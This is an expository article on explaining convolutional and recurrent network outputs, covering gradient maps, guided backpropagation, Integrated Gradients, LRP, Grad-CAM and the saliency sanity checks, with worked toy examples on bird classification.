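# Feature identification and learned explanations for convolutional and recurrent networks

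## What these networks compute and what would explain an output

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them until the formula's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Much of the work on images and language in the 2010s used two designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image and combines their responses layer by layer. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Both output a row of numbers. A CNN trained on bird photographs might give 0.84 for "western grebe", a black-and-white water bird, but the user cannot tell from that number whether the neck, the red eye or the lake behind the bird produced it.

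One approach, feature identification, works back from an output to the parts of the input, or the units inside the network, that drove it. The other trains a network to generate a reason in words along with the label, as *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) did for bird photographs. Both produce something that looks like an explanation, but it is hard to find out whether it reflects what the network used.

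### One photograph through a CNN

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network that takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each colour, or 147 weights in all. At one position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The network repeats this calculation at two-pixel steps across the whole image, producing a grid of responses called the filter's feature map.

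Next, the network replaces every negative response with zero, an operation called ReLU, $\max(x,0)$. It then applies pooling, which keeps only the largest response from each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in the bird's position. After a step that evens out contrast, 96 maps of 55 by 55 remain. The second layer's filters slide over these maps instead of over pixels, so they respond to combinations of first-layer patterns, and so on through five convolutional layers. The convolutional layers end with 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two further layers combine all of these numbers in weighted sums, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit.

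A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 4 for western grebe, 2 for Laysan albatross and 1 for pelican. The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the albatross logit drops to 0, the grebe's probability rises to 0.94 even though its own logit is unchanged. Many explanation methods therefore start from the logit, which does not mix evidence for one class with evidence against the others.

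To see what each layer responds to, Zeiler and Fergus projected strong responses back to pixels. They found corners and edges with colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5. One layer-5 map responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that activated it most strongly otherwise had little in common. Grass is therefore part of the evidence that reaches the final layers, even when the label names an animal in the foreground.

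The bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used differs near the top. Gao, Beijbom and colleagues (2015), in *Compact Bilinear Pooling*, fed 448-by-448 images through a CNN with 512 maps in its last convolutional layer, so each location $s$ has a list $x_s$ of 512 responses. Bilinear pooling multiplies every response at a location by every other and adds the products over all locations:

$$B = \sum_{s} x_s x_s^{T}$$

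The result has 512 × 512, or about 262,000, entries. A large entry means that two patterns, say "red" and "small and round", tended to occur in the same place, which helps distinguish similar birds. Gao and colleagues then compressed the entries with random projections and got similar accuracy with about 2% as many numbers. These methods work well for classification, but they make the output hard to explain because the sum over $s$ drops the location and each compressed number blends many pairs of patterns, so it has no meaning of its own.

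### What a gradient is

For a training photograph with a known label, the loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class: zero when $p$ is 1, and larger as $p$ falls. For each weight one can ask how fast the loss would change if that weight grew by a tiny amount while everything else stayed put. The answer is a derivative, and the full list of derivatives is the gradient. Training moves every weight a small step $\eta$ against its derivative,

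$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and repeats this over many examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one pass from the output down to the first layer. Zeiler and Fergus ran this on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in batches of 128. It took about 12 days on one graphics card.

The same backward pass can also be used to explain an output. With the weights fixed, it computes the derivative of the western grebe logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the logit would respond to a slight change in that pixel. This derivative is about the simplest form of attribution, a number that measures how much an input feature (a pixel, region, word or time step) contributed to one output.

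A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. If a ReLU unit's input is −3, its output is zero and stays zero under a small change, so its gradient is zero. Increasing the input by 4 would make the output 1. Sensitivity to small changes is therefore different from contribution to the output, and much of the research on attribution is about how to get from one to the other.

### One short sentence through an RNN

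Take the phrase "a red eye". The network first turns each word into a list of numbers $x_t$. It then updates its hidden state $h$ once per word:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights, the same at every step, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. In a toy version whose hidden state is a single number, suppose "a" contributes 0, "red" 1 and "eye" 0.5, $U$ is 0.8, and there is no $b$. The state is 0 after "a", 0.76 after "red" and 0.80 after "eye". Without "red" it would end at 0.46, so "red" accounts for much of the final state even though it is no longer an input at the third step.

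A further set of weights turns the hidden state into logits. To guess a species from a sentence, the network can use the logits after the last word. To write a sentence, it produces one logit for every word in the vocabulary at each step. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next word, and the program draws a word and feeds it back as the next input until it draws an end marker. Hendricks and colleagues generated their sentences this way with LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory cell whose learned gates keep, add or release information.

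Credit is harder to assign here than it looks. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, scored how well a sentence matches a photograph by averaging the hidden states over the sentence and multiplying the average with the image's features $\theta(v)$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \theta(v)^{T} h_i$$

The score is an exact sum of one term per word, and Reed and colleagues pointed out that it can be traced back to each time step for diagnosis. But the term at "eye" depends on a hidden state that already reflects "red". A large term therefore shows when evidence entered the sum, but that evidence may have come from an earlier word.

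### Where the two approaches come from

The pairing of feature identification with learned explanations goes back to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA sketched three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features or include a part that generates explanations. "Interpretable models" meant more structured or causal alternatives, such as lists of rules. "Model induction" meant treating any trained model as a black box and inferring a simpler approximation from its behaviour. As examples of deep explanation, DARPA cited Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations and Hendricks and colleagues' sentences explaining bird classifications.

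Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the programme started in May 2017. That November, its manager listed four approaches to deep explanation on one slide of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017): "Attention Mechanisms", "Modular Networks", "Feature Identification" and "Learn to Explain". An attention mechanism computes weights over parts of the input, and a person can inspect those weights. A modular network produces its answer by combining small networks, each with a labelled function. The slide also had the labels CNN and RNN and a sentence about a downy woodpecker with a red spot on its crown, which matches an output from the bird paper nearly word for word.

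Feature identification studies an output that an existing network has already given. Learning to explain means building a second output, which requires someone to supply examples of reasons. DARPA's descriptions of this second approach do not quite agree. DARPA suggested in its 2016 call that a second network might generate explanations without identifying the features that the first had learned. In an interview for AFCEA's trade-press article *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning described a second network that would explain how the first arrived at its answers. The aim Gunning described is far more ambitious, because a network with no information about the first one's features has no evident means of reporting on them.

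### Two meanings of "because"

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations from justifications, and chose to produce justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. An introspective explanation describes how the network reached its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification gives reasons why the output fits the visible evidence, whatever the network did internally, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes".

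The same conjunction means different things in the two sentences. The first makes a causal claim about a computation, which one could test by switching filter 2 off. The second makes a claim about a bird and a species. It holds if the bird in the photograph has red eyes and red eyes count in favour of western grebes, even if the label came from a coin toss. A good justification must still fit the photograph and be class-discriminative, meaning that it tells the class apart from similar ones. For example, a large bird with a white neck and a black back, in the water, could also be a Laysan albatross, so the justification needs to mention the red eye, which distinguishes the two.

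Faithfulness and plausibility are measures of an explanation's quality, and they are independent of that distinction. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the network used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In an example Gunning gave AFCEA, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow, because every wolf photograph it had learned from had snow in it. A sentence about the wolf's muzzle and ears would be plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the snow would be faithful, but it would look like a malfunction to a viewer who expected to see a wolf outlined. Ranking explanation methods by how sensible their results look would therefore mark down the method that had found the defect.

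Plausibility and faithfulness also need different tests. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people, as Hendricks and colleagues did when they had bird watchers rank sentences. To test faithfulness, they have to change the network or its input, for instance by repainting the grebe's eye black and checking whether the logit falls. An introspective explanation aims to describe the computation, but it can fail this test by describing it badly. A justification can pass if the classifier happened to rely on the red eye, though readers can't tell from the sentence whether it did.

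The 2016 paper never claimed that its justifications describe the network, so it is unfair to judge the paper by whether they do. Faithfulness still matters to people who use the system. Hendricks and colleagues also argued that users are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions, and trust in a classifier ought to depend on how the classifier works. If a justification would have read the same for a classifier that looks only at the water, any trust it adds has no basis.

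### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species. Birds suit the purpose because they share the same parts, but some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers, so explanations must be specific. The task was also hard for the methods of the time, and Wah and colleagues' baseline classified 10.3% of uncropped photographs correctly. Five years later, the classifier used for the written explanations reached 84%.

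Besides the species label, each photograph has a box around the bird and the position and visibility of 15 parts, all marked by paid online workers. The final position of each part is the median of five workers' clicks. The workers also answered 28 questions about colour, pattern and shape, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes; belly colour alone has 15 options. Researchers in this field call such attributes concepts, meaning properties that people can name. A researcher can use the part and attribute labels to check whether a highlighted region lies on the eye, or whether an internal unit responds to red. Wah and colleagues warned of errors and subjective judgement in the labels. Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, so a network first trained on ImageNet may already have seen part of the test set.

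Reed and colleagues collected the sentences later. They reported ten single-sentence descriptions per image and ran experiments with one to ten of them. Hendricks and colleagues wrote that there are five per image, but ten is the right figure for the collection.

How the workers wrote the sentences matters more than how many they wrote. Reed and colleagues did not tell them the species, and asked for at least ten words on visual appearance alone, without the bird's name, its actions or the background. The workers therefore described each bird without trying to justify a label, and it may take several sentences to identify a species. Because the sentences were meant to omit backgrounds, a network that learns to write from them has almost no examples of mentioning the water around a grebe, even if a classifier recognizes grebes by that water.

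## Tracing an image classifier's score back to pixels and regions

Most methods that work backwards from a CNN's output start from the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. Some use this derivative unchanged. Others change how the backward pass treats ReLU, add up derivatives along a series of images, distribute the logit layer by layer, or stop at the last convolutional layer. Each produces an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph. Maps of the same photograph can differ considerably between methods, so interpreting one requires knowing how it was computed.

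### The gradient of one class score

If a classifier only computes a weighted sum of pixels, its weights already explain its output, because a pixel with a large weight has a large effect. A CNN is not a weighted sum, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that one can approximate it by a weighted sum close to any particular photograph $I_0$:

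$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. One backward pass computes all the entries of $w$. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour $k$, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. A bright spot in the map $M$ is a pixel where a small change would move the logit a lot. Because of the absolute value, the map does not show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the logit.

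Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and entered the method in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. A segmentation program took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, grew a region by colour, and drew a box around it. With five guesses per photograph, the error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without boxes.

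The contest rewarded maps that fall on the object, though, so a faithful map would score badly if the network relied on the grass in the background. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise the same objection to scoring maps by human-drawn boxes, using the example of a cabbage butterfly photograph in which the leaf also received credit.

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because in a deep network the derivatives of neighbouring pixels can differ abruptly. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps from many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added and each needing one backward pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that if the derivatives keep their signs, this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Averaging absolute values is also common, but the resulting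 map is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

### A score that has stopped rising

A worse problem than speckle is that the gradient can miss the evidence altogether. Take a toy classifier with two input features, a red eye ($x_1$) and a white neck ($x_2$), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

so either feature alone is enough for the full score. For a bird with both, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Lower $x_1$ to 0.99 and the sum is 1.99, but the output is still 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and the gradient map is blank even though the whole score comes from these two features. This is called saturation. It doesn't take an exotic network to produce it, since $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ computes the same function for these inputs.

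Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-feature version, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to motivate a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input differs from a reference input, such as a black image, in a single feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so the gradient violates sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value, another popular variant, does not help because the product is still zero. The map for a photograph would rarely be entirely blank. More likely, pixels with little influence on the score would stand out because the important ones have saturated.

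### Changing the backward rule at ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus's method for projecting feature-map responses back to pixels, usually called deconvolution, differs from computing the gradient only at ReLU. It works backward through the network one layer at a time. At a pooling layer, it puts each value back at the position the maximum came from, which the program recorded during the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the pooling and filtering steps are exactly what backpropagation does.

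Backpropagation passes a signal down through a ReLU unit if the unit was active when the network processed the photograph. Deconvolution ignores that and passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a version that requires both, now known as guided backpropagation:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

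$R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above, $f^l$ is the unit's activation, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four made-up units show the difference:

| Unit's input on the photograph | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
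| −5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues made this change because they had replaced every pooling layer with a convolution that moves in steps of two pixels, which left no recorded maximum positions for deconvolution to use. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that those positions are central to how deconvolution recovers a pattern. Guided backpropagation works without them. Like the gradient, it needs one backward pass, and its maps are much cleaner, often with crisp outlines of the object.

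Guided backpropagation's result looks clean, but it omits evidence against the class. The second unit in the table was active, and its signal of −3 means that a stronger response there would have lowered the logit. Guided backpropagation drops this signal, so its result is no longer the derivative of the logit. It also does not solve saturation. In the one-feature example, the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1, which both deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard, so the feature again gets zero.

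### Adding up gradients from a reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, deals with saturation by looking at the score on its way up. It starts from a reference input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. For an image with a black reference, this amounts to fading the photograph in from darkness. The method averages the derivative for each pixel along the way and multiplies it by how far that pixel moved:

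$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy classifier, with $(0,0)$ as the reference, the inputs along the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and their sum is $2\alpha$. The score rises until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and each derivative is 1 up to that point and 0 after it. Each feature's average derivative is therefore 0.5 and its value changes by 1, so the red eye and the white neck each get an attribution of 0.5.

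The two attributions add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This property, completeness, holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, including those built from ReLU and pooling. To see why, write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum over all features of the derivative times the distance moved. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

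$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the reference, it must account for the whole difference in score. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 steps. An Integrated Gradients map therefore takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller value along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead switches the features on one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the output over every order. The output rises only when the second feature is switched on, so each feature gets half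 the credit. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can also satisfy this condition.

The reference matters just as much. Suppose the toy classifier's reference has the red eye half present, at $(0.5, 0)$. The sum along the line is then $0.5 + 1.5\alpha$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha = 1/3$. The red eye gets $0.5 \times 1/3 = 1/6$ and the white neck gets $1/3$. The neck now has twice the eye's credit, although the classifier and the bird have not changed.

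For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black reference because the network's score for a black image is close to zero. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any pixel that is black in the photograph, so the black pixels on a grebe's crown and back get no credit, however much the network relies on them. Sarpong and Commey call the black reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They also cite work in which switching from a zero to an average reference flipped the sign of most attributions. The network also never saw anything like the half-faded images along the path in training, so its derivatives there may mean little.

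Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms to justify their method because every experiment they could think of had the same ambiguity. When a map looks wrong, the network or the method may be at fault, and if the test alters the image, the alteration may be to blame. This is a fair reason to want guarantees, but a guarantee about arithmetic does not determine which reference or path suits a given question, and those choices can change the map completely.

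### Sharing out relevance layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the derivative with a bookkeeping rule. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its logit. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

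Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contribute 4 and −1 to it, for a total of 3. The inputs share the relevance in proportion to their contributions, so the first gets $4/3 \times 6 = 8$ and the second gets $-1/3 \times 6 = -2$. The shares add up to 6, so the step preserves total relevance. The first share is larger than 6 because the first input also offsets the second's negative contribution. Each lower neuron adds up the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels in one backward pass.

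The shares can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. If the contributions were 4 and −3.9, their sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 240 and −234, even though the neuron was barely active. A variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.5, the shares shrink to 40 and −39, but they now total 1, and the other 5 units of relevance are lost. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions, and practitioners often use different rules at different depths of the network. Researchers have also extended the rules to LSTMs.

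Because LRP has several rules, it can produce different maps for the same photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the related objection that LRP can also produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible input but are wired differently inside. They argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical maps, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The gradient meets it because it depends only on how the output responds to the input, but LRP in general does not. Sarpong and Commey hold that LRP's standard rules do meet it for particular families of networks. They also report that in a ReLU network without constant terms, the ε-rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. LRP's distinctive behaviour therefore comes from constant terms and from mixing rules.

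LRP's best-known success resembles the case of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an image classifier that did well at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. The LRP maps put much of the relevance on a line of text in the bottom corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from a source that tagged its pictures there, and the classifier had learned the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse. The maps alone only suggested that the tag mattered, and these edits confirmed it. Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test photographs carried the same tags. The classifier was an older design that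 summarised hand-made image measurements, not a CNN, but the same reasoning applies to CNNs.

### Stopping at the last convolutional layer

Pixels are often the wrong unit. A person wants to know whether the network used the bird's head or the lake, and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer have a position for each broad region of the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses these maps directly. It applies to networks that average each final feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then take a weighted sum. Leaving out any constant term, one can reorder the logit of class $c$ so that the positions come first:

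$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the CAM value at position $(i,j)$. Since the logit is the average of these values, CAM's division of credit between positions is exact and needs no backward pass. But many networks do not compute their logits this way. For example, the network Zeiler and Fergus described has further layers between its last feature maps and its logits.

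Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, removes the restriction by calculating the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect on the class's logit of raising feature map $k$. Take two maps of 2 by 2 positions with weights 2 and −1:

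$$2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 5\\ -1 & 4\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}0 & 5\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap highlights the right half of the image. The evidence in the left half is slightly against the class, but ReLU sets it to zero, so it looks the same as no evidence. The weights depend on the class, so the map for "western grebe" can differ from the map for "Laysan albatross" on the same photograph. On the kind of network CAM requires, this method and CAM produce the same map apart from the scale and the final ReLU.

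Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, which stops well before the pixels. The resulting map is coarse. If the final feature maps are 6 by 6, it has 36 values for a photograph of 50,176 pixels, so each value covers nearly 1,400 pixels. The software stretches this grid smoothly over the photograph, which makes the map look more precise than it is. A grebe's eye would take up a small part of one cell, so the map could not separate it from the surrounding feathers. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

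Averaging the gradient can also lose evidence. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a response of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the logit's derivative is 1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 at the other two positions. The derivatives average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map a weight of zero, even though its top left response supports the class. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each response by its own derivative, which gives 4 at the top left.

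### Randomising what the network learned

By 2018 researchers had about a dozen ways to make such maps and tended to compare them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not require knowing what the right map looks like. If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a widely used CNN trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the top layer down. After each step, they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. They also randomised one layer at a time. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise and got values very close to zero.

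In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, and it has not learned what distinguishes one digit or item of clothing from another. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

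The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with random weights. A doctor looking at either map would see well-marked bones and might well conclude that the network was using the right parts of the image.

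Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. Once the top layers were random, the pattern of positive and negative values bore no relation to the original. But the bird was still visible in the map after several more steps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially for digits on an empty background. The bird visible in an Integrated Gradients map may therefore come from the photograph rather than the model.

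Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. To explain why a CNN might behave like one, they analyzed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In an even patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible whatever the filter's weights are. They said only that the same is "perhaps" true of deep networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel, whom they cite, had reached a similar conclusion from theory, that under certain conditions guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image.

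Later work disputed how much the tests show about a method in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) calls the weight-randomisation results "distribution-dependent", meaning they depend on the images and the task. Its experiments put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Only one object determines each network's label, so the right answer is known. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer either method.

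The two findings are compatible. In a photograph dominated by one bird, almost any method will outline the bird, whether or not the network is trained, so the original test could hardly show a difference. When the image contained two objects, the one that guided backpropagation highlighted depended on the weights, so the method does not ignore the network entirely. This doesn't help the doctor with the X-ray, who has only one object to look at and could not tell a trained network from a random one.

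A second re-examination, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), supports the original dividing line. Every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified reacted to randomised weights, including DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a reference input. The rank correlation with the original map fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomised. A separate measure of how well the maps predict the network's output did not clearly worsen until randomisation reached the second or third layer, so how quickly a method appears to fail depends partly on the measure.

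A map can pass these tests by changing with the weights and still credit the wrong pixels, as the gradient does in the saturated toy example. Researchers therefore also delete the highlighted pixels and either check how the output changes or retrain the network on the altered images.

### Changing the map without visibly changing the picture

Several groups have shown that people can often manipulate an attribution map to get the one they want. Sarpong and Commey summarise experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, in which nearly imperceptible changes to images substantially changed the attribution map but left the classifier's output almost the same. The results cover plain gradients, gradient-times-input and Grad-CAM.

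A small change to the input can shift credit from one feature to another because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is continuous, but its gradient can jump where two linear pieces meet. For example, a max-pooling layer computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first feature gets all the credit. Raising the second feature by 0.02 increases the output only to 1.01, but the gradient becomes $(0, 1)$ and the second feature gets all the credit. A photograph has many thousands of pixels and a deep network has a great many of these boundaries, so many small changes could shift the credit.

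Each gradient correctly describes the response to a tiny change at its own point, but the map is not a stable account of which features matter for this picture. Averaging over noise helps. When the noise is much larger than 0.02, SmoothGrad gives each feature about half the credit on both sides of the crease, but the map then describes the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood of images instead of at the image in question. An auditor's practical worry is that whoever supplies the photographs also has some control over the explanations.

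### How the methods compare in 2026

Sarpong and Commey's survey compares the methods by the computation they require, their mathematical properties and their results in randomisation tests. The table combines the survey's findings with those of Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | Backward passes | What the attributions add up to | Effect of randomising the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
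| Input gradient | 1 | No fixed total | Map changes | Saturation, speckle |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | No fixed total | Map hardly changes | Drops negative signals |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | Output minus output at the reference | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Depends on reference and path |
| LRP | 1 | The logit, under the basic rule | Map changes (ε-rule) | Depends on the rules chosen |
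| Grad-CAM | 1, to the last convolutional layer | No fixed total | Map changes | Coarse, averages away some evidence |

The survey rates Grad-CAM slightly lower than Adebayo and colleagues did, giving it a partial pass on randomisation because its variants behave differently. It also lists deconvolution as a failure.

Sarpong and Commey say that the field has settled on a small set of methods for CNNs, with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for regions and Integrated Gradients and a few others for pixels. But these methods often disagree. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement reveals little about the network unless the methods share the same reference, path and notion of a missing feature, because otherwise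 they measure different things. The toy examples support this argument. Still, a user with two conflicting heatmaps of a grebe has to decide which one measures the right thing, and few published heatmaps come with enough detail to tell.

Grad-CAM is popular more because it is convenient and has worked in practice than because of its theory. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) call it the most used tool for images processed with CNNs, but also a heuristic without solid theoretical backing. They chose it for their experiments because pixel-level methods react to generic edges. They compared CNNs trained in the usual way with CNNs trained to place images of the same class close together in an internal space. The second kind tended to give more faithful and more stable maps, though the maps differed less between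 classes. A heatmap's quality therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and a method that works well on one network may do worse on another with the same accuracy.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. It was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, so the results may not carry over to CNNs. They removed patches in the order each map ranked them and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell, with a lower score meaning a more faithful map. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, the same as one of the transformer methods, while a random order scored 0.512. HiResCAM, which is meant to correct Grad-CAM's unfaithfulness, scored worse than Grad-CAM, at 0.417.

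Those figures come from blocking the patches inside the network's attention. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, Grad-CAM and the random order scored almost the same, 0.347 and 0.355.

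## Removing parts of the input to find what the output depends on

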